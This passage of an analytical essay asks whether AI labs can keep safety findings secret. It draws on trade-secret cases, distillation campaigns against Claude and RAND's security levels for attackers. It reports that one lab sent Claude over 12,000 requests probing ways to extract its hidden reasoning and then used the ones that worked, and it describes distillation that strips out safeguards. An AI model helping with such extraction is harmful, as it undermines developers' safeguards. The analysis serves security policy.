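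In June 2026 the judge refused to acquit Ding of theft or grant him a new trial, but put off the question of espionage, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, though the seven theft convictions stand. He said nothing at the trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In his view, the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government".

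On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

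The US government has also acted outside the courts. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing. The accusation is the department's view, and the sanctions add no public evidence that Chinese officials received the files.

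The case is therefore a proven theft by an employee who wanted to build a business in China, although people often wrongly cite it as a proven case of state espionage. An acquittal for lack of proof does not rule out that an official saw the files, but the trial gave little reason to think that one did. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the documents to anyone, or that he opened them in his personal account after uploading them. They did allege that he sent MiraclePlus a demonstration video in which he explained Google's technology as if it were his own.

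It is also uncertain how much a rival could have gained from the files. Prosecutors argued that the files would have let Ding skip large parts of designing an AI supercomputer. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defense, found it very implausible that anyone could replicate the system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Some Chinese employers had already turned Ding down because they thought his experience was too specific to Google.

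### The break-in at OpenAI in 2023

Many safety findings are much shorter than Google's design documents and easier to use. Their theft would probably look more like the 2023 breach at OpenAI, which Leopold Aschenbrenner cited in his dispute with the company. According to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read a forum where staff discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems that held the company's code and models.

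OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023. The public learned of it from the newspaper in July 2024. The company believed the intruder was a private individual, and it did not inform the FBI.

A staff forum is nearly useless to someone who wants to steal a model, but it may be enough for someone who wants a safety finding. If a researcher writes that a widely used test fails to catch a certain kind of deception, and a colleague replies with the cause and a fix, anyone who reads the two messages learns about the failure and how to correct it. A reader can also learn from messages about failed experiments, which labs seldom publish and which a rival would otherwise have to repeat.

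This doesn't apply equally to every safety finding. Someone who read a discussion of an interpretability tool would learn the idea behind it but would still have to write the code and train the tool on a suitable model. A working cyberattack might depend on details that nobody would post in a general forum. No public account lists what the intruder read, so there is no evidence that an important safety finding leaked through the forum.

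OpenAI's conclusion about the intruder's identity is hard for outsiders to assess. The company may have had good evidence, but an individual can work for a government or sell information to one. OpenAI made no report that would have prompted the FBI, which investigates foreign espionage in the United States, to check.

### Incidents in 2026

In a more recent case, OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room on September 30, 2026. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to study the device and trace it to an employee who had planted it a few days earlier.

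The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. According to the complaint, cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. He had also repeatedly asked about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars through a workplace software tool. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which recorded him going in and checking behind the television. The complaint also says he left a bag unattended in another room with his wallet, identification and a second recorder inside.

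OpenAI dismissed him, and FBI agents arrested him on October 9. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The complaint does not explain what he wanted the recordings for, and no court has decided whether he is guilty.

Evidence of a link to a state has so far come from arguments about bail. Prosecutors cited the engineer's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, and on October 19 a judge ordered him held as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the plane tickets on which his wife and infant son left the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), a summary of reporting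 by WIRED, says prosecutors alleged in a court filing that the royal was recruiting him for a job on a Saudi AI project, which could explain at least some of the contact. A foreign job offer may make a defendant more likely to flee, but it doesn't show that anyone abroad asked for the recordings.

A Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI was out on bond by November 25, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

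OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover what people said in the room. If executives discussed an unpublished test result while the recorder was running, and someone retrieved the recording, the finding could have leaked even if no files left the network.

In 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee in an investigation of chip smuggling, according to The Next Web's report on Ding. Smuggled chips can give a rival the computing power to use a finding, but they don't reveal the finding.

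In a securities filing, Anthropic has described job applicants with false identities. An applicant who was hired would, like Ding, have permission to read internal documents. A state that cannot break into a lab's network could therefore try to get someone hired there, although an ordinary fraudster who wants a salary may also use a false identity.

Contractors also used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without authorization. Using a model doesn't give someone its weights or the lab's research, but it could still reveal some findings the lab wants to withhold. Anthropic's researchers used this model to discover their improved attacks on HAWK and AES. Someone with access to it and enough expertise to ask the right questions might find such a weakness again, even if Anthropic had kept its results secret. A rival could also train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation.

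The table compares the three cases in which someone took information from inside an AI company or, according to prosecutors, tried to.

| Case | Attacker | Material taken | State link shown | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee with permission to read the files | 1,255 documents on AI chips and computing systems | None proved; the government is appealing the acquittal | About 19 months |
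| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | An outsider; OpenAI believed it was a private individual | Staff discussions | None | Not public; staff learned in April 2023 |
| OpenAI conference room, 2026 | An employee, according to prosecutors | Possibly conversations | Alleged contacts with Saudi officials and a royal; none shown to concern the recorder | A few days |

### Inferring from the thefts that came to light

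Known cases show that secrets can leave a leading AI company without sophisticated means. Ding used a note-taking application to steal them. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the acquittal ruling's description of his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it went unnoticed for a year and a half. RAND grades attackers from lone amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and no public evidence places Ding or the forum intruder near the top of that scale.

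Ding's success as an amateur is a reason to think a state could do the same, but he was already a trusted employee who could open the files. Most foreign intelligence services would have to recruit such a person, place one or break in from outside. If a lab limited a finding to 20 people, a state would need one of those 20 or a way into their computers. Ding took widely available documents, so his success is little evidence of how hard that would be. His thefts also took place in 2022 and 2023, and labs have changed their defenses since.

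Outsiders also can't tell from these cases how often attempts succeed, because companies rarely disclose the ones they stop.

None of the cases shows a state taking a safety finding. This is reassuring only to the extent that such a theft would be likely to become public. For that to happen, the lab would have to notice the theft and work out who was responsible, and then the lab, a government or a journalist would have to disclose it. Google took 19 months to notice a theft. In the OpenAI forum case, the company noticed the intrusion and reached its own view of who was responsible, but outsiders heard nothing for more than a year.

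The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against theft if thefts are likely to become public. Suppose states had stolen findings from AI labs 20 times, and each theft had an independent 50 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that all 20 would remain hidden is about one in a million (0.5^20), so the lack of known cases would be very strong evidence against theft on that scale. If each theft had only a 5 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that all 20 would remain hidden rises to about 36 percent (0.95^20). At 1 percent, it is about 82 percent, and the lack of known cases would be almost no evidence either way.

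These percentages are illustrative, and real thefts would not be independent, because catching one spy might expose everything that spy had taken. Nobody knows the true figure, but there are good reasons to think it is lower for a careful state than for the thieves in the known cases.

Ding's own case provides one such reason. Google found the main theft because he went on stage in Beijing and advertised his experience with its technology. A spy working for an intelligence service would not need to raise money from investors. If Ding had skipped the presentation, Google would probably not have received the tip, and it had already closed its earlier inquiry. He might have boarded his flight on January 7 with the files on his own computer, without Google knowing.

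Theft of knowledge is also hard to recognize, because the original documents stay where they were. If a Chinese lab began to use a training method that an American lab had withheld, the American lab might suspect theft, but the Chinese researchers could have found the method themselves or learned it from a former employee. A safety finding may be harder to trace than a technique that improves a product, because a rival can use it internally, for instance to test its own models, without releasing anything that reveals it.

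None of this is evidence that states are stealing safety findings. Marc Andreessen's assumption that China downloads American AI research every night fits the public record only if almost all of those thefts go unnoticed or undisclosed. The record also fits the opposite assumption, that states have taken very little. Treating the lack of more known cases as a sign of skillful theft would make Andreessen's assumption impossible to disprove.

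A clean incident history is therefore weak evidence that withholding a finding would keep it secret. It could mean that the lab's security works, that nobody capable has tried, or that someone has succeeded without leaving a trace. The lab could learn more by placing a harmless invented finding among its real documents, hiring experts to steal it by methods a state might use, and measuring how often they succeed and how long its security team takes to notice. Unlike the public record of thefts, this test would also capture failed attempts and undetected thefts.

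## What rivals learn without breaking in

Rivals could still learn some of a lab's findings even if its security team caught every thief. A rival can question the lab's models, hire its researchers, study its products or do the same research itself. None of this requires stealing files, and much of it is legal. How much a rival learns this way depends on the kind of finding. For example, a model's answers show how its developer trained it to behave, but they don't contain the developer's notes on failed experiments.

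### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original version, which Google researchers described in 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible answer. People now use the word more loosely for any training on a stronger model's outputs, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A developer that wants to distill another company's language model typically goes through these steps:

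1. It collects prompts that exercise the ability it wants, such as programming tasks or physics problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, usually through an API (the connection that lets customers' software use a model), and saves the answers.
3. It discards the answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining answers word by word.
5. It has its own model attempt many more tasks and rewards the successful attempts. The teacher's answers are no longer needed at this stage.

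A model's answers are most useful for training another model when they include the reasoning it writes out before answering, because the second model can learn from that reasoning how to approach similar problems. Anthropic therefore shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning.

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google uses it to turn its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash series, as Helen Toner explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner is interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

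On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies also said that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models.

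Two days later Anthropic published figures of its own. In February it had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers later campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
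| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Added an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | Forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Forwarded selected customers' requests and extracted hidden reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Recorded Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean it up |
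| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

The totals cover different periods, so a larger total doesn't necessarily mean a higher daily rate. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000. The other two labs used resellers. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to American models, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges.

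Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. In a letter of June 10, Anthropic had reported 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The daily peak comes from a later count that covers different dates, mostly after the letter.

The companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. None of the six companies in the agencies' advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to an inquiry sent outside office hours, as 林 (2026) reported in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. China's commerce ministry called the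 American accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

A Chinese company is also distinct from the Chinese state. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which doesn't mean the government ordered them. A legal analysis in Just Security raises the concern that the extracted abilities will reach Chinese military and intelligence systems through the government's policy of fusing military and civilian technology.

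### Which safety findings the answers carry

Anthropic lists coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and the ability to use tools and work independently as the main targets. None of these is a safety finding, but if a finding has changed how a model behaves, some of that change shows in its answers. Refusals show which requests the developer trained the model to turn down and the wording it uses. A rival could send thousands of harmful requests, save the refusals and train its own model to respond the same way. The rival's model would then have much of the behavior, even if the rival didn't know how the original developer produced it.

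Student models can also pick up traits that nobody meant to copy. A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to say it was Claude and got DeepSeek-V3 to say OpenAI had created it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. These answers suggest distillation but don't prove it, because the internet is now full of text written by other companies' models.

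Safety seems to have transferred badly in the reported campaigns. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model, and *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, contains a similar warning. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, so training on the answers can't copy them. A company that collects solutions to programming tasks will also get few refusals for its model to learn from. Anthropic found in its research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. A rival can therefore acquire the abilities without the safeguards, and if American labs withhold their safety methods, it has to develop its own.

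A model's answers don't reveal the design of an unpublished evaluation, a failed experiment or a tool that researchers use to look inside the model. A developer's records of the failures it has discovered are also private, but anyone with access to a released model can find the failures still present in it. One of the labs in Anthropic's report sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but without seeing any internal list of Claude's weaknesses, the lab found some that worked and used them in a larger campaign. A developer that keeps quiet about such a weakness gains some time to repair it, but others may find it too.

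Researchers disagree about how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. The American agencies called it the core of the companies' development strategy. Toner thinks it probably isn't even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own attempts, and that copied answers mostly provide a starting point. Nathan Lambert makes a similar case in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. The agencies allege that Claude Fable 5 helped to train Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the timing makes this unlikely. Beren works at Zyphra, which distills other models itself, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion that Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation.

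If Chinese labs depend heavily on American models' answers, a finding that doesn't show in those answers may stay out of their reach for a long time. If their progress comes mainly from their own research, they are more likely to make the same finding themselves, so secrecy protects less, even though distillation looks less threatening.

### Staff who move and talk

A researcher who changes employer can remember and pass on almost any kind of finding. Toner notes that valuable techniques frequently spread between companies and countries this way, and safety findings can too. Someone who has spent a year on a lab's safety team will remember, for example, that a promising training method failed after months of work.

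Knowledge of failures is especially hard to contain. If a former employee warns a new team about an approach that failed, the team never runs the experiment, so the old employer has nothing to detect. Remembering a result leaves no record, unlike Linwei Ding's upload of more than a thousand files. Employers can sue over trade secrets, but courts generally let people use their skill and experience in a new job.

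Staff movement doesn't necessarily take findings to China. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of how labs with less computing power compete, reports that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It suggests that pay is part of the reason the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. When staff leave a leading American lab, their knowledge will often go first to another American company, or to one like Mistral AI in France. It may take a further job move or conversation to reach China, and details can get lost along the way. But these are averages, and a determined state could get a particular finding by hiring one well-placed person.

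Researchers can pass on information faster by talking than by changing jobs, but they usually pass on less. Epoch AI lists gossip among the ways innovations spread, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's remark about San Francisco parties also described gossip. At a conference, a researcher can reveal a lot by saying "we tried that and it didn't work". Casual talk is less likely to give a rival an interpretability tool, because the listener would still have to build it.

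People also give away secrets by typing them into software that another company runs. An employee of a Chinese technology company used what looked like DeepSeek to analyze internal documents, and DeepSeek forwarded the request to Claude, Anthropic's model. The American lab thus received the full specifications and strategic objectives of a flagship Chinese AI program without trying to. A safety researcher who pastes an unpublished test result into an outside service takes the same kind of risk.

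### What a released product shows

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users. The release still showed competitors that training a model to reason at length before answering produced large gains. Several labs had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had shown it was possible. A lab that knows an approach works can put far more money and people into it than one that is still guessing.

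No product on sale revealed Enrico Fermi's graphite measurement, which Aschenbrenner uses to argue for secrecy. If the United States had sold a working graphite reactor in 1941, German physicists would have known that Walther Bothe's result was wrong without reading any American paper. AI labs sell products based on their discoveries, so they routinely reveal this kind of information.

A product can reveal a safety result too. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to distill the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards degraded the attempt so much that Zhipu gave up. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model expressly because they judged their safeguards weaker. They had compared the safeguards on three models without seeing any of the labs' documents. They also learned that strong protection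 against distillation is achievable, though not how Anthropic had built it. That knowledge would help Zhipu if it ever wanted to protect its own models.

Much safety work changes nothing that a customer can see. A model's answers are the same whether or not its developer has examined it with a sparse autoencoder. A customer usually can't tell whether the developer tested the model for deception well, badly or not at all. A rival can read the general results in the summaries that SB 53 requires, but the tools and test questions can remain private.

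Labs can also restrict access to a model so that rivals have less to observe. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Outsiders have a much harder time uncovering a finding about an unreleased model than one about a model with millions of users.

### How long rivals take to catch up

DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The team had little public information to work from.

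DeepSeek did some of the work itself. As Beren points out, it also trained a version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without starting from examples of reasoning. But the American agencies say DeepSeek used outputs from American models to train R1. The four months may therefore reflect a mixture of original research, distillation and clues from o1.

A gap between release and reproduction reflects every route open to the rival, possibly including theft, so closing off theft could only have made the gap longer. The count also starts on the day of release, when the first lab may already have had the technique for months. A lab that could rule out theft might therefore keep a head start of more than four months on a similar discovery, particularly if it delayed the product.

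Training methods also take time to use. Epoch AI points out that even if a rival knew how to copy an innovation on the day it came out, it would need a new training run, which might take three months. A rival could use an evaluation or a working cyberattack almost at once, because neither requires a training run.

Epoch AI finds that the gap in ability between the best American and Chinese models has not changed much over time, and it expects American labs' advantage in computing power to keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years. Knowledge also flows from Chinese labs to American ones. DeepSeek, for example, has published influential techniques for making models cheaper to train and run. When US officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 on stolen abilities, some researchers pointed to the model's technical innovations and the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI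 experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Rivals who can invent such techniques can presumably also rediscover some that American labs withhold.

These examples all concern capabilities. Safety findings could take longer to rediscover, because a lab racing to release products may assign few people to safety and can't tell from a competitor's sales that a solution is valuable. They could also take less time, since many evaluations need only a model and a good idea for a test.

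*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), an older study by the economist Edwin Mansfield, covers a much wider range of industries, using data from 100 American companies. On average, rivals learned of a company's decision to develop a major new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year. Mansfield described several of the same routes, including staff changing jobs, informal contact among engineers, professional meetings and rivals taking products apart.

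He studied ordinary competition between companies, where a leak might go to a competitor in the same city, so a foreign state might have had to wait longer. But companies can only report the leaks they know about, so some secrets may have escaped sooner than their owners realized. The study is best read as evidence against assuming that industrial secrets normally last for many years. The AI examples are few and famous, so they don't show that secrets now leak faster in general.

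### Findings that secrecy could still protect

Supporters of withholding can fairly reply that all these routes are slower and less complete than reading the finding itself. A rival with only the finished product may learn that a problem can be solved but still need months to solve it. So if theft were impossible, secrecy would delay a rival's access to most findings, though the length of the delay would vary widely.

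Secrecy would least protect training methods whose effects show in a released model. A rival can see that the method works, collect examples of the resulting behavior and look for a way to produce it. Failures that remain in a released model are also hard to keep secret for long, because outsiders with enough patience and accounts can find them.

Evaluation designs, interpretability tools and failed experiments are easier to protect because they leave little or no trace in the product. A rival would have to learn about them from people or repeat the work. The main lesson of a failed experiment may get out in conversation. A complicated tool would stay secret longer, since a rival needs the details and few people remember all of them.

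Secrecy would best protect a finding that concerns an unreleased model, involves technical detail that nobody could pass on in casual talk, and is known to only a few people. The methods behind the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 probably fit this description. A Chinese lab might still find similar weaknesses on its own. The companies gave other researchers a reason to look by announcing that the weaknesses exist, as OpenAI did for reasoning models when it released o1. Saying nothing would have hidden more from rivals, but it would have given users of the affected cryptography no reason to hurry to replace it.

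## The security level at which withholding would work against a state

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI leave the methods behind their cryptographic discoveries out of every paper and product, a spy may still obtain them. How much security a lab needs depends on how hard an attacker is willing to try. RAND has published two scales that match defenses to attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes the protection that model weights would need against five grades of attacker. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems.

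Level four is the lowest level on the scale for insights that RAND expects to stop most routine operations by leading states. A lab needs level five to protect a finding that a state has made a top priority, and RAND says only that this level could "plausibly" stop most such operations. Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level three of a five-level scale in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

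### Five grades of attacker

RAND's grades, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), apply to operations rather than countries, so one state can run operations of several grades at once. An operation at any grade can do everything that operations at lower grades can.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist's attempt |
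| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | A criminal group, an industrial spy or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | About 100, with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency |
| OC5 | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | One of the few operations that matter most to a leading state |

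An attacker at OC4 has state powers, such as legal cover for its agents and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 such operations a year. For scale, RAND cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

An OC4 operation costs up to $10 million, and an OC5 operation costs up to $1 billion, a hundred times as much. A state can therefore aim an OC4 operation at an AI lab without treating AI as exceptional. Dario Amodei has said that some of the labs' secrets are worth $100 million, ten times the maximum cost of an OC4 operation.

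These budgets can also overstate the cost of an attack. A state builds tools and networks of agents once and uses them against many targets, so each further operation costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that a software flaw unknown to its vendor stays undisclosed for an average of 6.9 years after an attacker finds it. A state can use the same flaw many times in that time.

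Insiders belong to OC3 because of their access, even if they have little money or technical skill. Linwei Ding, who copied files that Google allowed him to open, is an example. An intelligence service that recruited an employee like Ding could add money, training and technical support to that access.

### Why a finding is harder to guard than weights

RAND studied model weights first, partly because they are easier to protect. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most people who use the model never need to read the file itself. At the second level of RAND's scale for weights (WSL2), a lab keeps them only on servers, not laptops. At WSL3, staff reach them only through software designed to make copying difficult. At WSL4, the lab adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and at WSL5 it stores the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that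 serve customers. The lab has two independent layers of security at WSL3, four at WSL4 and eight at WSL5.

A limit on outgoing data protects a very large file, such as a model's weights, much better than a short document. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days of uninterrupted copying. A ten-page description of a finding might take up 50 kilobytes, which the thief could copy in a twentieth of a second at the same speed.

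Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use four properties, including size, to judge how exposed a piece of know-how is. Short findings are the hardest to protect.

Secrecy also depends on how many people need to know the finding. A lab can let most employees use a model without giving them its weights. But to apply a new safety training method, it has to explain the method to the engineers who run the training, the staff who prepare the data and the people who test the result. A spy could recruit or overhear any of them, or break into their computers.

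Findings are also stored in many places, so locking down the code for a training method doesn't protect the slides that describe it to executives. For this reason, the security levels in the RAND study cover the whole organization, including its buildings, staff and suppliers, instead of assigning particular protections to particular types of know-how.

The last property is whether outsiders can detect the finding from the lab's products, as they can with many failures in released models. Internal security can't completely hide a finding that outsiders can detect this way.

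A lab can protect its weights strongly without protecting its findings as strongly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a company could reasonably hold its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thought attackers were more interested in the weights. But stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build a model, so a lab must secure its weights to a suitable level before additional measures for insights help much.

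### What the experts feared most

Both scales are based on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people for the 2024 study, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recruited 20 experts for the 2026 study. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed in writing. The researchers also interviewed eight experts at length.

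The participants judged whether attackers of each grade could use each route into a lab, and how well various protections would block it. The researchers combined the answers into scores and looked for security levels at which attackers seemed stronger than the proposed defenses. They adjusted the levels accordingly and asked for another round of comments.

The final list has 44 routes in nine categories. Five involve computer systems: running unauthorized code, misusing someone's login, undermining access controls, bypassing them, and exploiting weaknesses particular to AI. The other four are human intelligence, surveillance and interception, physical entry, and attacks through suppliers. RAND had already identified 38 of the routes as ways to steal weights, and it added six for insights, mostly because people can explain an idea aloud or show it on a screen, which they can't do with a terabyte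 of weights.

Human intelligence, meaning the use of people to obtain secrets, worried the participants most. It includes bribery and blackmail, but an employee can also give a secret away unintentionally in a conference talk or over dinner. Network monitoring software can't detect these slips. The participants also thought that even amateurs could use some routes to a lab's secrets, because those routes depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

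Some of the newer risks come from the labs' own AI tools. If an internal coding assistant can read the company's entire codebase, it may answer an employee's question with material from a project they don't have permission to see. A lab that restricts a finding to 20 people therefore also has to restrict what the assistant can read.

These rankings are informed opinion, not measured success rates. RAND lists three participants with expertise in human intelligence but only one in AI safety and one in AI research, so the study draws on more expertise in spying than in how security affects research. In the 2024 study, the experts agreed much less about states than about amateurs and criminals, so the estimates are least certain for the attackers that matter most to the case for secrecy.

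### Levels one to three

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, with a hypothetical company that has found a much cheaper recipe for training models. Dr. Chen, who selects training data there, needs to know how the secret recipe depends on the data. If the company has almost no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.

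**ISL1** is meant to stop amateurs. The company requires a second proof of identity at login, encrypts its communications and monitors important computers for intrusions. These measures cost little. Dr. Chen, like any employee, can still open the other team's files and read the recipe, so an attacker who steals one employee's login can read everything.

**ISL2** is meant to stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. Employees can open only the files their jobs require, and the company encrypts every device that holds sensitive research. It also trains staff in security, follows a set procedure when employees leave, and protects whistleblowers. If Dr. Chen needs information from another team, she has to ask her manager, who asks that team's leader. She receives a summary of what she needs without seeing the recipe. These measures are still inexpensive, but they rely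 on managers' judgment about what to share.

ISL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. The company divides its research into formal compartments, each with a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone inside the recipe's compartment writes Dr. Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques. The software records the transfer and alerts the security team because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. An insider who tried to gather secrets from many compartments would leave a record of these requests.

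The company also bans personal devices and removable drives from its research, controls copying and screenshots, and watches for unusual behavior by employees. Some of these controls target the kind of copying that Ding did at Google. Employees notice the restrictions in their daily work, though RAND compares them to what defense contractors already accept.

### Levels four and five

At **ISL4**, which is meant to stop most OC4 operations, the company encrypts each compartment with its own keys and no longer relies on ordinary software to keep compartments apart. An attacker who takes over every server in Dr. Chen's compartment still can't read the files in another. The operating system marks sensitive files and anything copied from them, and blocks attempts to save them somewhere unauthorized.

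Two people must now approve Dr. Chen's request, and her copy of the summary contains a unique marker. If that marker turns up at a competitor, the company can trace the leak to her copy. The company also plants slightly altered versions of its secrets, such as a recipe with one changed setting, and watches for them elsewhere. These markers help identify a leak after it happens, but by then the company may have lost its lead.

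The main protection against an employee who works for a foreign government is to divide research into compartments, so that no employee has access to all of the company's secrets. The company may never detect such a person, but the foreign service would have to recruit several people to get all the secrets.

At **ISL5** the compartments occupy separate, shielded buildings and buy equipment from separate suppliers. Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question to an administrative office whose staff may see that she has asked it but not its technical content. Two researchers in the other building write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it to a handover point on a removable drive. An attacker who has compromised her whole compartment would still need new recruits or another break-in to reach the recipe.

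The two levels make heavy demands on the researchers themselves:

| | ISL4 | ISL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | Only from a few approved office locations | None on protected insights |
| Travel | Prior approval, above all for high-risk destinations | Security review and senior approval; a complete ban for some roles |
| Publications and social media | Company review of anything that may touch on sensitive work | The same review |
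| Conversations | Soundproof rooms for the most sensitive subjects | Only inside approved secure areas |
| Vetting | Disclosure of relationships that could expose staff to pressure; monitoring of movements and communications | Government clearance or an equivalent check, in addition |
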